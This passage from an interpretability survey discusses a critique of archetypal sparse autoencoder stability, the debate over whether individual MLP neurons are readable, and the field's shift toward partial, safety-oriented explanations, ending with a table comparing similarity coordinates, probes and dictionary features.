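Brzozowski and Chung dispute the explanation for the stability. Every archetypal run starts with its directions exactly on the cluster centres, and Fel's runs used the same centres, so the two dictionaries were identical before training. The ordinary autoencoders they were compared with started from different random directions. The archetypal dictionaries may agree after training only because neither moved far from where it started.

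Brzozowski and Chung started an ordinary autoencoder from the same cluster centres to separate the effect of the restriction from that of the starting point. They used Fel and colleagues' published example code, which works on DINOv2 patches from pictures of rabbits, and repeated the test on Pythia-160m. The distances are 1 minus the stability, so lower distances mean greater stability. $R^2$ is the share of variance explained.

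| Autoencoder | Distance, images | $R^2$, images | Distance, language | $R^2$, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, started at cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

On the same scale, Fel's results for DINOv2 were 0.458 for TopK and 0.073 for the archetypal version. So an ordinary autoencoder with the right starting point is about as stable as Fel's archetypal one, without the restriction. Brzozowski and Chung also switched off the restriction in the archetypal code and got figures identical to the last row, as expected, because the two models are then the same. In their runs, the restriction made the dictionaries less stable and somewhat less accurate, especially on language.

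A low distance in the last row isn't a reason to trust those features either. Brzozowski and Chung argue that features can be trusted only if runs start apart and converge, which they call stabilisation. They tested this on Pythia-160m with random starting points for both kinds of autoencoder, measuring the distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run's dictionary. The archetypal runs began at a distance of about 0.88 and were still at 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while the ordinary runs reached 0.17. The archetypal restriction therefore allowed some convergence but slowed it.

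Brzozowski and Chung also object to the use of cosine similarity. If all embeddings share a large common offset, every pair of directions looks similar, just as shifting the whole toy space by (1, 0) raised both similarities from 0.80 to 0.95. Random pairs of cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.30 on images and 0.36 on language, and subtracting the mean brought both to almost zero. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would have removed the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published notebook or library. An average of 0.30 between random centres is too small to account for a stability of 0.93, so the starting point seems to explain more of it than the offset does. Brzozowski and Chung say their main conclusion doesn't depend on the metric.

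Brzozowski and Chung's experiments are much smaller than the ones they criticise, covering one class of images and one layer of one small language model. They took their settings from Fel's code and didn't search for better ones. The restriction might help elsewhere, but the original comparison can't show that it does, because its archetypal runs all started from the same points. Brzozowski and Chung make no claim about the method's other benefits, and they didn't repeat the tests with classifier weights and collages. An ordinary autoencoder started at the cluster centres might do well on those tests too.

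A formula from Zhang and colleagues suggests that archetypal dictionaries have a drawback, which is that they merge related concepts more readily. When adjusted for these dictionaries by a rough argument rather than a proof, the formula multiplies the threshold for merging by $1 - k/K$, where $K$ is the size of the concept family and $k$ is the number of its members present. With two of three fruits present, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.17, so apples and pears would merge into "fruit" much sooner. The effect is weaker in large families. Simulations showed the predicted shift.

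A fixed starting point still has some value for users, because two teams could train dictionaries from it and share one set of labels. However, they couldn't cite the agreement between their dictionaries as evidence that the labels are true.

### Reading the neurons themselves

A dictionary is a second model trained to imitate the inside of the first, and some researchers now doubt that it is needed. In this debate, a neuron is a single unit in one of the network's MLP layers, which process each token separately. It computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the model's running state. Like a dictionary feature, a neuron therefore has a direction and an activation, but the model itself uses it.

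Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) says that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these concepts.

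Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread this evidence. He and his colleagues at the company Goodfire did preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". They estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

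Cammarata attributes the change to both better models and better tools. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 was readable, but 99% to 100% were after improvements to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. Many of the apparently unrelated patterns that a neuron detects are also linked by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

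Cammarata acknowledges that the number of concepts a neuron responds to depends on the observer's judgement. The 90% figure changes with the cut-off for weak activations and with what counts as one concept. For example, his team's tool marked some of the "Titanic" neuron's activations as unrelated, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Observers who are free to look for a connection will usually find one, so the 90% figure needs a test that requires them to make predictions.

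*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides part of such a test for a larger Qwen model. AI agents described neurons in words, and a judge model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text. The judge was 95% accurate, but this task is fairly easy. A harder test simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token from its description alone. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

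Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this sparsity figure comes from a single model, and applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one function, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But a complete explanation of one token in the largest model would be hundreds of times as long as one in ASIF, which uses 800 stored pairs.

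Tracing a particular answer may take far fewer units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, the sets of units that together produce a given behaviour. They found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap 2026, Anthropic) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Contributing only one concept at a time is a weaker condition than Cammarata's single job, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different prompts.

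One of their examples shows a limitation of labelling by inputs. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect on the output is simple, but its inputs look like an arbitrary mixture, and the automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. Labelling features from their most activating inputs could miss the same kind of regularity. Labelling with a stored photograph could miss it too, because the photograph shows what lies near an input but not what the model does with that input.

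Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal vectors into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy positions in the text can corrupt the averages this lens uses. They propose an improved version, which may change some of Shone and Dunlap's individual readings.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than probe-like classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons are therefore more useful for detection when no labelled examples are available. The paper also reports that they steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

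### Settling for partial explanations

Feature dictionaries were part of a larger plan to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that this was historically the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but that its priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and partly because the company needs to find out why its models have misbehaved in particular incidents. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

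This changes the standard for comparing the methods. A dictionary that explains 89% of the variance in an embedding falls well short of a complete account, but the missing 11% may not matter for finding out whether the crowd affected one answer. Similarity coordinates leave out almost nothing before sparsification, but they give a user no way to test for the crowd. For a question of that kind, it makes sense to combine the methods, using ASIF's trace to find the stored pairs that mattered and then a probe or a labelled feature to find out what the picture shares with them.

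| | Similarity coordinate | Probe | Dictionary feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a dimension refers to | One stored example | A property chosen in advance | A direction learned from many embeddings |
| Who supplies its meaning | The collection supplies the example, and the user has to guess the respect of similarity | Whoever labels the training data | A person or a language model that looks at the most activating inputs |
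| Whether the model uses it | Yes in ASIF, no if someone adds similarities to a finished model | Unknown without an intervention | Unknown without an intervention (a neuron, by contrast, is part of the model) |
| How researchers test it | Deleting stored pairs, attributing the similarity to parts of both inputs, sufficiency proofs | New labelled data, control tasks, removing the direction | Accuracy of the rebuilt embedding, agreement between runs with different starts, predicting activations from the label |
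| How it fails | The match rests on a respect that the user doesn't see | The probe learns the task itself, or finds information that the model ignores | Concepts merge, features change between runs, or the label covers only part of what the feature does |
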